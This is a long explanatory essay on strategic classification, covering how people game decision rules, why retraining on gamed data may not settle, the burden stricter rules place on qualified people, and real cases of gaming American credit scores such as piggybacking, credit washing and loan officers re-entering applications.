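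Dong and colleagues also assume that only people in the undesirable class, such as spammers, game the rule. Without this assumption, the best spam filter might work well only if honest senders disguised their messages too, just as the college's threshold of 75 relies on qualified applicants to raise their scores. The assumption also makes learning easier. Honest senders would send the same messages under any filter, so the provider can calculate how a slightly different filter would have treated them. For spammers, the provider learns only how well the current filter did, and has to try small variations to find out how to adjust it.

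As more people arrive, the average regret per person shrinks towards zero. This requires costs that rise more than proportionally with the size of the change, as the square of the distance does. It also requires learning everyone's true class afterwards. An email provider may learn this from users who report spam, but a bank usually can't find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

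### Why retraining may not settle down

Many organisations retrain their models on recent data and hope that this will keep up with the gaming, without ever trying to work out how hard it is for people to game them. Suppose the college whose applicants can all raise their scores by 15 points does this, starting with a threshold of 60. Each year it finds out whether each applicant, accepted or rejected, was really qualified. It then picks the whole-number threshold that would have made the fewest mistakes on that year's recorded scores, and keeps the old one if no other would have done better.

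In the first year, everyone with a true score between 45 and 60 shows a score of exactly 60. Judging by that year's records, a threshold of 61 would have kept them all out and cut the error from 15 percent to 1 percent. But when the college adopts 61, everyone with a true score between 46 and 61 shows a score of 61, and the error is 14 percent. The college moves to 62, then 63, and the error falls by one point each year. At 67, unqualified applicants who game their way in are 8 percent of all applicants, and qualified ones who do so are 7 percent. A threshold of 68 would have kept out both groups, along with another 1 percent who are qualified and have true scores between 67 and 68. That would also have been an error of 8 percent, so the college stays at 67 and never reaches 75, which would have eliminated the error.

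In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of this process. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcomes or data it is meant to predict. Gaming is one example. Another is a bank charging a customer a high interest rate because it expects a default, which makes default more likely. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces related ideas to work on economic forecasting in 1928.

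If θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise when the model is in use, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θ),

where ℓ measures the loss on each case. The performatively optimal model has the lowest such risk. In strategic classification, this is the rule that Jury would find by working backwards. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that it produces itself, so retraining has no reason to change it. The college's threshold of 67 is stable without being optimal, whereas 75 is both.

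Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if people respond weakly enough. Let ε be the most that the data can change per unit of change in the model, β how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Retraining two models multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, a model that starts 8 units from the stable one is at most 4 units away after one round of retraining, 2 after two, and 1 after three. Under some further conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one.

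If the factor is 1 or more, or if the response is sudden, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. A model that predicts 1 produces only zeros, so its retrained version predicts 0, which produces only ones, and the cycle repeats forever. Retraining never reaches the best prediction, which is one half.

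These jumps are common in practice because many decision-makers use a threshold to turn a prediction into a yes or no, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. When the college raises its threshold from 60 to 61, people with a true quality of 45 or 46 who had been gaming their scores up to 60 have to reconsider whether to game at all, and some of their scores fall by 15 points at once. The convergence theorem does not cover such jumps. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that the earlier analysis also leaves out responses that are smooth but strong.

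A few honest people can prevent retraining from settling. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) proves that, in the standard model, the desirable stable points disappear if any share of the population does not respond perfectly. Suppose that 10 percent of the college's applicants never game. The college again raises its threshold from 60 to 67, one point a year. But the records at 67 now include honest applicants with scores between 60 and 67 whom the college wrongly rejected. A threshold of 60 would have admitted them, and returning to it seems to carry no risk because hardly anyone unqualified shows a score in that range. So the college returns to 60, the applicants who game adjust, and the cycle starts again. The college's error varies between about 8 and 13.5 percent, although a fixed threshold of 75 would have kept it at 1.5 percent.

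The same work argues that perfectly informed and rational people would produce sudden jumps that researchers often don't see in real data. It proposes a model in which people respond with some error. If applicants misjudge the threshold or how far they can move, their scores spread out instead of piling up at one point. A small change in the rule then changes the data only a little, which makes a stable rule easier to find.

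Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining with real credit records from 18,357 people. They let applicants change three of the ten features: the share of available credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of property loans. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the features were hard to change and failed to converge when they were easy to change. Updating the model in small steps instead of refitting it each time also converged for small values of ε, even though none of the values tried was small enough for the theorem to guarantee convergence. The theorem's limit may therefore be stricter than many practical cases require. But the simulation assumed that every applicant shifted their features by the same amount in response to a given model, so it left out the differences between people that make gaming hardest to correct.

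### Costs, information and other people

Much of the theory still assumes that the decision-maker knows what it costs people to adapt and that people know the rule. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025), for example, assumes both, and also that people adapt whenever they gain by it. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) tries to replace this perfectly rational response with more realistic behaviour.

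The best rule depends heavily on how many people respond. In Georgia, only about 12 percent of households just above the threshold for benefits got below it by asking for another interview. If 12 percent of the college's applicants could move 15 points and the rest never gamed, a threshold of 60 would misclassify just 1.8 percent of all applicants. The threshold of 75, which was meant to be robust to gaming, would misclassify 13.2 percent, all honest applicants scoring between 60 and 75. In this example, the higher threshold is better only if more than half of the applicants game. A decision-maker who assumes that everyone will respond may therefore do more harm than the gaming would.

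*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) observes that people who don't know the rule will still try to improve their chances, as students do when they retake an admissions test or choose easier courses. Keeping a rule secret therefore changes how people game it but does not eliminate gaming.

A decision-maker that doesn't know what people can change can still learn a good rule under some conditions. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, describe manipulation as a map of which sets of features a person can switch to. If each person has at most k options, the decision-maker can still learn any type of rule that it could learn without gaming. This holds even if it doesn't know the map, as long as it has a finite list of possible maps that includes the true one.

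But learning is harder if the decision-maker sees only the altered features. When people arrive one at a time and the decision-maker knows the map, the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of k, the number of options each person has, if it sees each person's original features first, and with k itself if it sees only what they show afterwards. With 1,000 options per person, those factors are about 10 and 1,000.

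Most models also assume that one person's choices don't affect another's. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the school that counts books, where books will become more expensive if all parents buy more of them. Gaming can also become riskier as more people do it. A few applicants who falsely claim to be top of their class may go unnoticed, but if many do so, the university may start to check.

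Each person's best response then depends on what everyone else does, and there may be several possible outcomes. Hossain and colleagues show that if the cost is the square of the distance moved, and the effects between people are symmetrical and sufficiently regular, there is only one outcome and the decision-maker can compute it efficiently. Including these effects makes the model more realistic, but the decision-maker must know them as well as the costs.

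Sommer, Hikri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets*, argue that the rule itself creates the costs of adapting to it. When a rule rewards a feature that people can buy, demand for that feature rises and sellers set a price. Suppose that the college's threshold of 75 makes coaching so expensive that applicants will now pay to raise their scores by at most 10 points. The college will then reject qualified applicants who score between 60 and 65 before coaching, who are 5 percent of the total. A threshold of 70 would be right at the new price, but setting it would change the demand for coaching and therefore the price. The college has to find a threshold that is still right at the price it leads to.

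Prices may also take time to change. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, cite reports that when American colleges made admissions tests optional during the pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell in later years, while applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. They model a university that knows this year's admissions rule will affect next year's costs of gaming, but not exactly how. The university chooses the rule that does best over both years, assuming the worst plausible costs next year.

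They compared this university with one that ignored the effect on later costs, using simulated applicants based on real distributions of test scores and activities. Each test had 100 applicants a year. In the first year, the forward-looking university misclassified slightly more applicants than the other, 26.8 compared with 25.9. In the second year, it misclassified 7.4, while the other misclassified 23.7. Both universities knew the new costs by then, so the forward-looking one gained mainly because its first rule had raised the cost of later gaming.

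Over the two years, the number of unqualified applicants who gamed was 41.1 under the short-sighted rule and 15.7 under the forward-looking one. But the number of qualified applicants who gamed was higher under the forward-looking rule, at 23.7 compared with 11.0, so some of the gain in accuracy came from putting a greater burden on them. The size of these effects depends on how strongly admissions rules influence later costs, and Alhanouti and colleagues chose the numbers for that influence themselves. A real university would have to estimate them from its own past applicants, many of whom would already have been gaming an earlier rule.

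## Who pays for gaming, and when is it real improvement?

When the college in the running example raises its threshold from 60 to 75, it eliminates its errors but not the gaming. At either threshold, those who game add 7.5 points each on average, so applicants as a whole spend as much effort as before. But qualified applicants now make that effort instead of unqualified ones, and they do so only to prove that they are qualified.

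### Social burden

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines this social burden as the least effort or money a qualified person would need to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people. In the college's case, 15 of every 40 qualified applicants need 7.5 more points on average to reach a threshold of 75, so the burden is about 2.8 points per qualified applicant. At a threshold of 60, the burden is zero.

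| Threshold | Error | Social burden (points per qualified applicant) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15% | 0 |
| 65 | 10% | 0.3 |
| 70 | 5% | 1.3 |
| 75 | 0% | 2.8 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever looking more qualified takes people more effort or money and looking less qualified takes none. Any rule more accurate than the one a decision-maker would choose by ignoring gaming also puts a higher burden on qualified people. The strategy-robust rule is the most accurate and has the highest burden of any rule worth considering, because a stricter threshold would burden qualified people more without making the decisions any better.

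The best choice may therefore lie in between. In the table, the first five points of the increase remove as many errors as the last five but impose only a fifth of the burden. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid organisation after a natural disaster. A strict rule would be cruel because the people who need help most may find it very hard to prove their need, but a lenient rule would waste scarce supplies on false claims.

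### When gaming costs some people more

Now suppose that only half the applicants, group A, can raise their scores by 15 points. The other half, group B, can raise theirs by only 5 because each point costs them three times as much. True scores are distributed the same way in both groups. With a threshold of 75, the college classifies everyone in group A correctly but rejects qualified members of group B whose true scores are between 60 and 70. If it lowers the threshold to 65, it classifies everyone in group B correctly but admits unqualified members of group A whose true scores are between 50 and 60. The college misclassifies 5 percent of all applicants at any threshold from 65 to 75.

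Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that the errors always run in this direction. Whichever sensible threshold the college picks, everyone it wrongly admits comes from the group with lower costs, and everyone it wrongly rejects comes from the group with higher costs. This holds even if the college knows both groups' costs exactly, as long as it must apply the same rule to everyone.

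The tie between 65 and 75 depends on every point being equally hard to gain. If points get harder to gain towards the top of the scale, neither group can raise its scores much there, so the gap between them shrinks and the strictest threshold makes the fewest errors. All of those errors are rejections of qualified members of group B. If points get easier to gain towards the top, the most lenient threshold is best for the college.

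Group B's burden is also larger. At a threshold of 75, a qualified applicant from either group needs 2.8 points on average, but each point costs a member of group B three times as much. Milli and colleagues show that the difference between the groups' burdens grows as the threshold rises. This difference can also grow when costs are equal but qualified members of one group start with lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A lender that raises its threshold to guard against gaming therefore adds more to the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers than on creditworthy white borrowers. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed what it costs to raise them, so the data support the direction of the effect but not its size.

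Making it cheaper for group B to raise their scores is an obvious remedy that can backfire. Suppose the college has set a threshold of 65 and then pays part of group B's coaching fees, so its members can afford 12 points instead of 5. The college can now raise the threshold to 72 without losing any qualified applicants, and its error falls from 5 percent to 1.5 percent, but no applicant gains. Group B gets the same places as before, and its members pay at least as much for them. Someone with a true score of 62, for example, used to buy three points at full price and now has to buy ten at 42 percent of it, which costs about 39 percent more. In group A, some unqualified applicants lose their places and many others have to game more to get in.

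Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the decision-maker chooses both the subsidy and the threshold in its own interest. In one of their cases, the decision-maker pays 44 percent of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the threshold from about 40 to 55 on a scale of 100. The old threshold admitted every qualified member of that group, while the new one excludes some of them, and nobody in either group is better off. The cases are constructed, so we can't infer from them how often real subsidies backfire. A college avoids the problem if it keeps admitting the same people when it lowers their costs.

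### Features that cause the outcome and features that accompany it

In all these examples, nobody's true quality changes. If the extra points came instead from study that made applicants better students, the college could leave its threshold at 60. Everyone who started between 45 and 60 would be qualified by the time they applied, so there would be no errors and no social burden.

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, illustrate the difference with a bank. A higher income may help people repay a loan, whereas education may be correlated with repayment only because both depend on social background. Suppose that in the bank's records, 90 percent of past borrowers with high incomes repaid, compared with 60 percent of the rest, and that the rates were also 90 percent for people with a degree and 60 percent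 for people without one. The bank then starts to reward both features. If 1,000 people with lower incomes raise them for good, and income caused the whole difference in repayment, about 900 of them will repay. If 1,000 people without degrees get them, and a degree has no effect of its own, only about 600 will.

If the bank ignored education, it would lose some information about an applicant's background. But Góis and colleagues show that the error of a model that uses such features has no upper limit once people change them. In their simulations, a rule based only on the causal feature stayed accurate when people went to greater lengths than the designer had expected, while a rule that used an accompanying feature did poorly.

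They also qualify the result about social burden. When a bank allows for people's responses, it usually becomes stricter, and applicants lose in the short run. In the long run, a loan that someone can't repay is bad for the borrower too. Suppose a loan is worth 10 to each applicant. Out of every 100 applicants, the stricter rule leads 20 to improve instead of gaming, so that they repay rather than default, and turns away 10 who would have defaulted. Applicants lose 100 in extra effort and 100 in refused loans, but avoid 30 defaults. As a group they are better off if each default would have cost the borrower more than 200/30, or about 6.7. This average can still hide large losses for people who would have repaid anyway and now have to work harder for the same loan.

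To reward the right feature, the bank must know what causes repayment. Miller and colleagues prove that no method of designing rules can avoid this problem. Suppose a method could always find a rule that makes people improve, or establish that none exists. It could then be used on programmers' skill and their contributions to open-source software, if one affects the other and programmers can change only their contributions. If the method finds a rule that raises skill, contributing must affect skill. If no such rule exists, skill must affect contributions. The method would therefore reveal the direction of cause and effect for every such pair, which is generally impossible from past records alone. An experiment could settle the direction, for example by getting some programmers to contribute more and seeing whether their skill rises.

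However, a rule can lead people to improve even if it uses only non-causal features, so checking for causal features isn't enough. An exam mark does not make anyone a better programmer, but a rule that rewards high marks will still lead to improvement if studying is the easiest way to get them. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example of such a rule.

### Which efforts can a rule reward?

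In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study a teacher who sees a student's marks but not how the student earned them. The student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test mark and the homework mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark only and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark only. If only the test counts, the student will cheat. If both count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the average and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student will study, even though studying is the slower way to raise either mark. The student will also study under any other weighting that gives each mark between a third and two thirds of the total.

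To match an hour of studying, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which is more than an hour. If studying added only 1 mark to each piece of work, 20 minutes of each would match it, leaving 20 minutes to spare. No choice of weights could then make the student study, nor could a more complicated rule that never penalises better marks.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this comparison is enough to answer the question in general. If any rule of this type can induce a particular mix of efforts, a simple weighted sum can too, and an algorithm can find the weights quickly. The same idea could help a site that ranks restaurants. An owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food improves both reviews and check-ins.

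The result assumes that the evaluator and the people being assessed both know how each effort affects each feature, and that those people respond perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to people who don't fully understand the rule or what causes what.

Repeating a test can also make honest effort more attractive, because skill lasts and a trick has to be repeated. Suppose gaining a point through real skill takes 3 units of effort and faking one takes 2. In a single test, people will fake. But if they keep 80 percent of a skill until the next test, learning a point now saves 2.4 units later. If they value effort saved later at 90 percent of effort saved now, that is worth 2.16 units today, so the net effort of learning the point is 0.84. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) use this reasoning in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*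 to design a series of tests with promotion and relegation. In this example, no series of tests can make people improve if faking a point takes less than 0.84 units. If faking takes more, a suitable series may work, but when a threshold is too far above the level below it, people fake their way up or give up.

### Better detection and advice to rejected people

Checking applicants' claims can make real improvement cheaper than faking it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan worth 1 to an applicant who can earn a credential for 0.6, inflate their income for 0.3 or overstate their assets for 0.2. An applicant who is caught faking loses the loan and pays a penalty, a combined loss of 2. If the lender catches 5 percent of fakes, the expected loss is 0.1, so overstating assets costs 0.3 in all and is the cheapest option.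 If the lender catches 40 percent, the expected loss is 0.8 and overstating assets costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

A detection rate slightly above 20 percent would have been enough in this case. Checks also flag some honest people by mistake, so more checking beyond that point adds false accusations without deterring anyone else. According to Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, a lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, although more frequent checks with milder penalties would deter people equally well and be better for society.

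*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders and borrowers who keep adapting to each other. Lenders are either moderate or strict. Good borrowers, who would repay, can put extra effort into their application or leave it as it is. Bad borrowers, who would default, can fake a better application at a cost of 1 or actually improve at a cost of 5, for a loan worth 50. In each population, strategies that earn above-average returns become more common.

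In the initial model, moderate lenders can't detect fakes. Strict lenders can, but they also reject good borrowers who make no extra effort and bad borrowers who have improved. When half the borrowers were good, all lenders became strict from every starting point the researchers tried. Good borrowers made extra effort they didn't need, and bad borrowers faked without success. When the researchers let moderate lenders detect every fake, 96 percent of starting points led to moderate lenders, good borrowers who made no extra effort and bad borrowers who improved. The researchers call perfect detection a strong assumption.

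They therefore also tried algorithmic recourse, which means telling rejected people what they could change to be accepted. Strict lenders gave this advice and accepted bad borrowers who followed it and improved. When each population started evenly split, all the bad borrowers ended up improving, but about 65 percent of lenders were strict and good borrowers still bore the burden of unnecessary effort. When most lenders started out moderate and most bad borrowers were already improving, the model cycled. Bad borrowers began to fake because lenders were moderate, lenders became stricter in response, and bad borrowers began to improve again. In this case, good borrowers ended up with no extra burden.

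The advice works in the model partly because Couto and colleagues assume that following it makes people better borrowers and that strict lenders catch anyone who uses it to fake improvement. A real lender that advised people to change a feature that is correlated with repayment but doesn't cause it would be teaching them to game the rule. The model uses no data on applicants, so it isn't evidence of whether real borrowers who are shown their scores become better borrowers or game the scores.

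Adapting faster didn't necessarily help the lenders. In a version without recourse where 85 percent of borrowers were good, 30 percent of starting points led to moderate lenders that accepted every fake. When lenders adapted five times as fast as borrowers, that share rose to 52 percent. Fast lenders probably become moderate to win back good borrowers before those borrowers have time to adapt to strict lenders.

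### Gaming as self-defence

An applicant with a true score of 65 who pays for coaching to reach 75 is gaming the college's rule, because the coaching does not make them more qualified. But the college set its cutoff at 75 because it assumed they would get coaching, and without it they would be wrongly rejected. Milli and colleagues cite evidence that creditworthy Americans routinely do similar things, such as opening credit lines just to raise their scores. It seems unfair to blame them for this.

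Sometimes the rule itself is the problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks on a model that estimates the risk to children in a family. The model counts past use of public services, including food stamps and public housing, and Eubanks argues that families may therefore avoid these services for fear of a high-risk label. A family that does so changes a feature without making its children safer, and may leave them worse off. The family is reasonably protecting itself from a rule that penalises it for getting help, though an official could call this gaming. We cannot tell from Eubanks's argument how many families act on this incentive.

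The distinction between gaming and improvement is still useful in these cases, because a decision-maker needs to know whether a higher score means higher quality. The same coaching corrects a mistake when the applicant's true score is 65 and causes one when it is 55. The college raised its threshold to keep out the applicant with 55, so the applicant with 65 needs coaching partly because other people game the score. In group B, an applicant with 65 can't afford the coaching, and the college rejects them although they never gamed anything.

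## How are credit scores gamed?

An American credit score is a number, usually between 300 and 850, that ranks people by how likely they are to repay their debts. Lenders use it to decide whom to accept and how much interest to charge. Three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) collect monthly reports from lenders on roughly nine in ten adults, and scoring companies use this data to build their models. The best-known score is FICO. Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues (2024) explain in *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* that FICO and its main rival, VantageScore, predict whether a person will fall about 90 days behind on a debt within the next two years.

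The score rises linearly with the logarithm of the odds of repaying, so the same number of points represents a much larger difference in risk at the bottom of the scale than at the top. Suppose that every 40 points doubles the odds, and that people with a score of 600 repay with odds of 10 to 1. About 9 percent of them would default, compared with 36 percent of people at 500. The default rate would be 1.7 percent at 700 and 0.3 percent at 800. A borrower who games their score from 500 to 600 therefore hides far more risk than one who games it from 700 to 800.

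### What a score is built from

The exact formulas are trade secrets, and the contracts that give researchers access to credit data generally forbid working them out. But FICO publishes the five categories it uses and the weight of each. The table orders the categories from easiest to hardest to change, based on a rough judgement.

| Category | Weight | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts owed | 30% | Paying off a card balance, or moving it elsewhere for a while |
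| New credit | 10% | Not applying for credit for some months |
| Credit mix | 10% | Taking out a different kind of loan, with its interest and fees |
| Payment history | 35% | Years of paying on time, while old late payments stay on file |
| Length of history | 15% | Waiting |

The weights describe how much each category matters overall, not how many points a particular person could gain. Someone who hasn't applied for credit in years gains nothing by waiting longer. Income and savings do not count, because the bureaus have not traditionally collected them. A borrower who loses their job keeps the same score until they miss a payment or run up their card balances.

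The two categories that are hardest to game make up half the score. Both concern the borrower's past, which nobody can honestly change, but a borrower can take on somebody else's credit history or get part of their own deleted.

### Piggybacking on a stranger's account

An American cardholder can add another person to their account as an authorised user, who may spend on it but does not owe the debt. The account's full history, including the years before the person was added, then appears on that person's credit file. Someone with no credit record can therefore gain twenty years of punctual payments within a month.

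In 2007 companies began to sell piggybacking, in which a buyer is added to a stranger's credit card account as an authorized user to raise the buyer's credit score. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) reports that buyers paid between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars, and that a cardholder could earn about 200 dollars a month by renting out an account. The buyer received neither the card nor its number, but the cardholder still took a risk, because a buyer who managed to get a card from the lender could legally run up charges. This is gaming in the strict sense, since the buyer becomes no better at repaying debts and has at least 1,000 dollars less to repay them with.

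Avery and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board estimated how much a buyer could gain. They had no access to the commercial formulas, so they used a model that the Board's staff had built by imitating the industry's methods. It scores people from 0 to 100, and one point is worth roughly five FICO points. They added the same imaginary card to each of 232,467 real credit files from June 2003. The card dated from March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. Only a tenth of real accounts were older or had a higher limit, so the results are close to the most that a buyer could expect.

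| Borrowers | Average score before | Average gain | Share of subprime borrowers who moved up a band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 28% |
| Oldest account under two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 43% |
| No more than two accounts of their own | 44.6 | 19.4 | 50% |
| Two or more recent delinquencies | 11.3 | 5.8 | 8% |

Lenders call the riskiest band of scores "subprime." The companies advertised to people with poor credit, but their product worked best for people who had only recently started borrowing, who gained the equivalent of about 110 FICO points. People with several recent delinquencies gained far less, and most stayed in the same band, because one good account could not outweigh their own record.

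About one person in a hundred lost points from the extra card. The model has a separate formula for people with very few accounts, and the card moved some of them to the formula for people with serious debts, which gave them lower scores.

The simulation doesn't show how many people rented an account. Avery and colleagues thought this would be difficult or impossible to find out, because a rented account looks like any other on a credit file.

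#### Why scorers can't just ignore these accounts

American law complicates the obvious remedy, which is to leave authorised users' accounts out of the score. In the 1970s married women complained that lenders reported joint accounts only in the husband's name, which left the wives with no credit history. Since 1975 a Federal Reserve rule called Regulation B has required lenders to report an account for both spouses if both may use it, and to consider such accounts when either spouse applies for credit. Lenders generally report all authorised users without marking which ones are spouses, so a scoring model cannot distinguish a spouse from a stranger who paid 1,000 dollars to be added to the account.

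Authorised users' accounts also carry some real information. Avery and colleagues refitted their model without them and tested both versions on loans that people took out later. Their standard measure was the widest gap, at any score, between the shares of bad and good loans that fall below that score. The gap was 57.1 points with authorised users' accounts and 57.0 without, so for most people these accounts hardly matter. They helped lenders most with people who had no more than two accounts of their own, for whom the gap fell from 42.7 to 40.2 when they were removed. These people could also gain most from piggybacking. The files date from 2003, before companies sold access to accounts, so the results show roughly how much honest accounts improved predictions.

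Fair Isaac announced in 2007 that its next version, FICO 08, would stop counting authorized-user accounts, to protect lenders from "a new kind of credit repair service". Some lenders then told the company that they needed these accounts to comply with the equal-credit law, according to American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08*. In July 2008, the company restored the accounts and added a patent-pending method that was supposed to reduce the effect of tampering while still giving credit to spouses and other genuine users, whom it estimated at more than 50 million (Fair Isaac, 2008). The company did not explain in its announcement how the method would recognise genuine users.

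Being an authorised user could raise a person's score by as much as 400 points under older versions of the FICO score and by much less under FICO 08, according to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*. The 400 points must be an extreme case, because even new borrowers gained only about 110 on average in the Federal Reserve's simulation. VantageScore ignored authorised users' accounts, so scoring companies did not all interpret their position under Regulation B, which places its duties on lenders, in the same way.

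### Histories borrowed from parents

Parents often add their children to a credit card as authorised users for free. Researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison analysed 16 years of credit data and found that about 16 percent of 21-year-olds are authorised users, nearly twice the share in 2010 (Money, 2026). Young people on a relative's card started out with scores about 30 points higher than others of their age, an effect the researchers called "nepo credit". The gain ranged from 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been on the card. Those on a relative's card were also 2.7 percentage points more likely to get a car loan and 2.9 points more likely to get a mortgage.

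The researchers then compared these authorised users with young people who had earned the same initial score themselves. The same score indicated a higher risk of missed payments for the authorised users. They were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind, and those whose borrowed credit histories were long were 1.7 to 1.9 points more likely. Their scores fell after a few years, but by then many already had the loan.

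This can be true even though the Federal Reserve found that authorised users' accounts make a score slightly more accurate. A parent's record may help predict whether a child will repay, but not as well as the child's own record would. FICO traditionally gave the two equal weight. A smaller weight for the parent's record would keep the useful information and remove most of the inflation, which is presumably what Fair Isaac was trying to do in 2008. A stranger's record should be even less predictive than a parent's, so the scores of people who pay to be added to a stranger's account probably understate their risk of default by more. The Rice and Wisconsin researchers studied families and did not test this.

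Adding a child to a parent's credit card is legal, and many parents do it to teach the child to use one, so it would be harsh to call it cheating. But the practice favours people whose parents have good credit. Bach, Campa and colleagues, in *Born to be (sub)Prime*, also find that inheriting a parent's credit history raises a young person's first score, and that first scores tend to persist.

### Deleting debts that were real

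A borrower with a bad record gains little from piggybacking but could gain a lot if the bad entries disappeared. Victims of identity theft can ask a credit bureau to remove a thief's debts from their file. Some borrowers falsely claim to be victims to get their own debts removed, which the industry calls credit washing.

Most of the figures come from companies with a commercial interest. TransUnion's *What is credit washing?* advertises a product that detects the practice. When a dispute succeeds, the bureau keeps the entry but stops showing it to lenders, which TransUnion calls suppression. Consumers' disputes led to about six times as many suppressions of charged-off accounts (debts lenders have written off as losses) in August 2025 as in January 2024. Of the accounts people opened after an identity-theft suppression, 31 percent were charged off early, compared with 6 percent of accounts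 opened by people with no suppressed entries.

That gap suggests that many of the hidden debts were genuine. If thieves had run up all of them, the victims should repay their own new loans about as well as anyone else. But thieves who still have the victims' details may have opened some of the new accounts, and TransUnion doesn't separate these from the victims' own.

TransUnion also estimates that nearly 10 billion dollars in losses disappeared from credit reports in 2024. Dishonest consumers aren't responsible for most of that, because by TransUnion's count lenders start 97 percent of charge-off suppressions, for instance as part of a debt settlement or because they didn't answer a dispute in time. If the debts were of similar size, consumers' disputes would account for about 300 million dollars. The suppressions that lenders start carry a similar risk of later default to those that consumers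 start, so a lender that hides an old loss as part of a settlement misleads the next lender about as much as a consumer who falsely claims identity theft.

Consumer advocates see the same disputes as a sign of inaccurate credit reports and poor investigations. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) cites a Federal Trade Commission study in which one in five consumers had a verified error on a credit report and one in twenty had a serious one. Some reports include other people's debts, and some list living people as dead. The credit bureaus have files on nine in ten American adults, so at those rates tens of millions of people would have an honest reason to dispute something. The NCLC also argues that the bureaus' automated investigations are so poor that people have to complain to the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), as five million did in 2025.

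Complaints about credit disputes rose from about 80,000 a month in 2023 to 520,000 in January 2026, according to FrankonFraud's *CFPB Cracks Down On Credit Washing As Complaints Soar* (2026), a post on a blog for the fraud-prevention industry. The post says experts believe the vast majority are bogus, but gives no evidence. The bureaus' trade association blames bots and credit-repair companies. Errors alone are unlikely to explain such a steep rise, unless credit files suddenly became much worse. But many of the complaints could still come from honest people who found an easier way to complain, or who complained again after the bureau dismissed them. To find out what proportion are bogus, someone would have to draw a random sample of disputes and check each debt against the lender's original records.

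Without waiting for such a study, the CFPB began requiring people to prove their identity, attest that their complaint is true, and wait at least 45 days after disputing an entry with a bureau before complaining. It did so within about a week of letters from two industry groups. These steps make false complaints harder to file, but someone with another person's bankruptcy on their file must also go through them. This is the social burden that Milli and colleagues describe, and it falls on people whose scores are too low because of somebody else's mistake.

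### Loan officers who try again

Bank employees, like borrowers, can have a reason to improve a credit score. In many banks, the employee who enters the borrower's details earns a bonus if the loan goes through. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010.

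The bank had taken all discretion away from its loan officers. Its computer combined five partial scores into a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), and rejected anyone whose rating was worse than the threshold. Officers could not overrule it, but they could change the details and ask for a new rating as often as they liked. They received a fee for each loan they made, whether or not the borrower later repaid. Getting a loan approved was worth about 20 times as much to them as improving its rating by one step. The bank's main systems kept only the last attempt, but one little-used risk system had stored all of them, which most officers did not know.

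In one case from May 2009, a customer with an income of 1,900 euros a month and debts of 23,000 euros wanted to borrow 4,000 euros. The computer rejected the application because its rating was 12, above the threshold of 11. The loan officer then changed the income entered to 1,950 euros and the debts to 10,000, which lowered the rating to 11. When the officer entered debts of 19,000 instead, the computer rejected the application again, so the officer changed the figure back to 10,000 and booked the loan.

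An officer might also try again to fix an honest typing mistake, so a second attempt does not by itself prove gaming. Berg and colleagues therefore checked which first ratings led to repeated attempts. Until the end of 2008 the threshold was 14, and officers made 2.09 attempts on average when the first rating was 14 and 3.23 when it was 15. In January 2009 the bank moved the threshold to 11 because of the financial crisis, without changing the officers' sales targets. The jump in attempts moved with the threshold, and officers now averaged 1.93 attempts when the first rating was 11 and 2.76 when it was 12. There is no reason to expect typing mistakes to follow the threshold.

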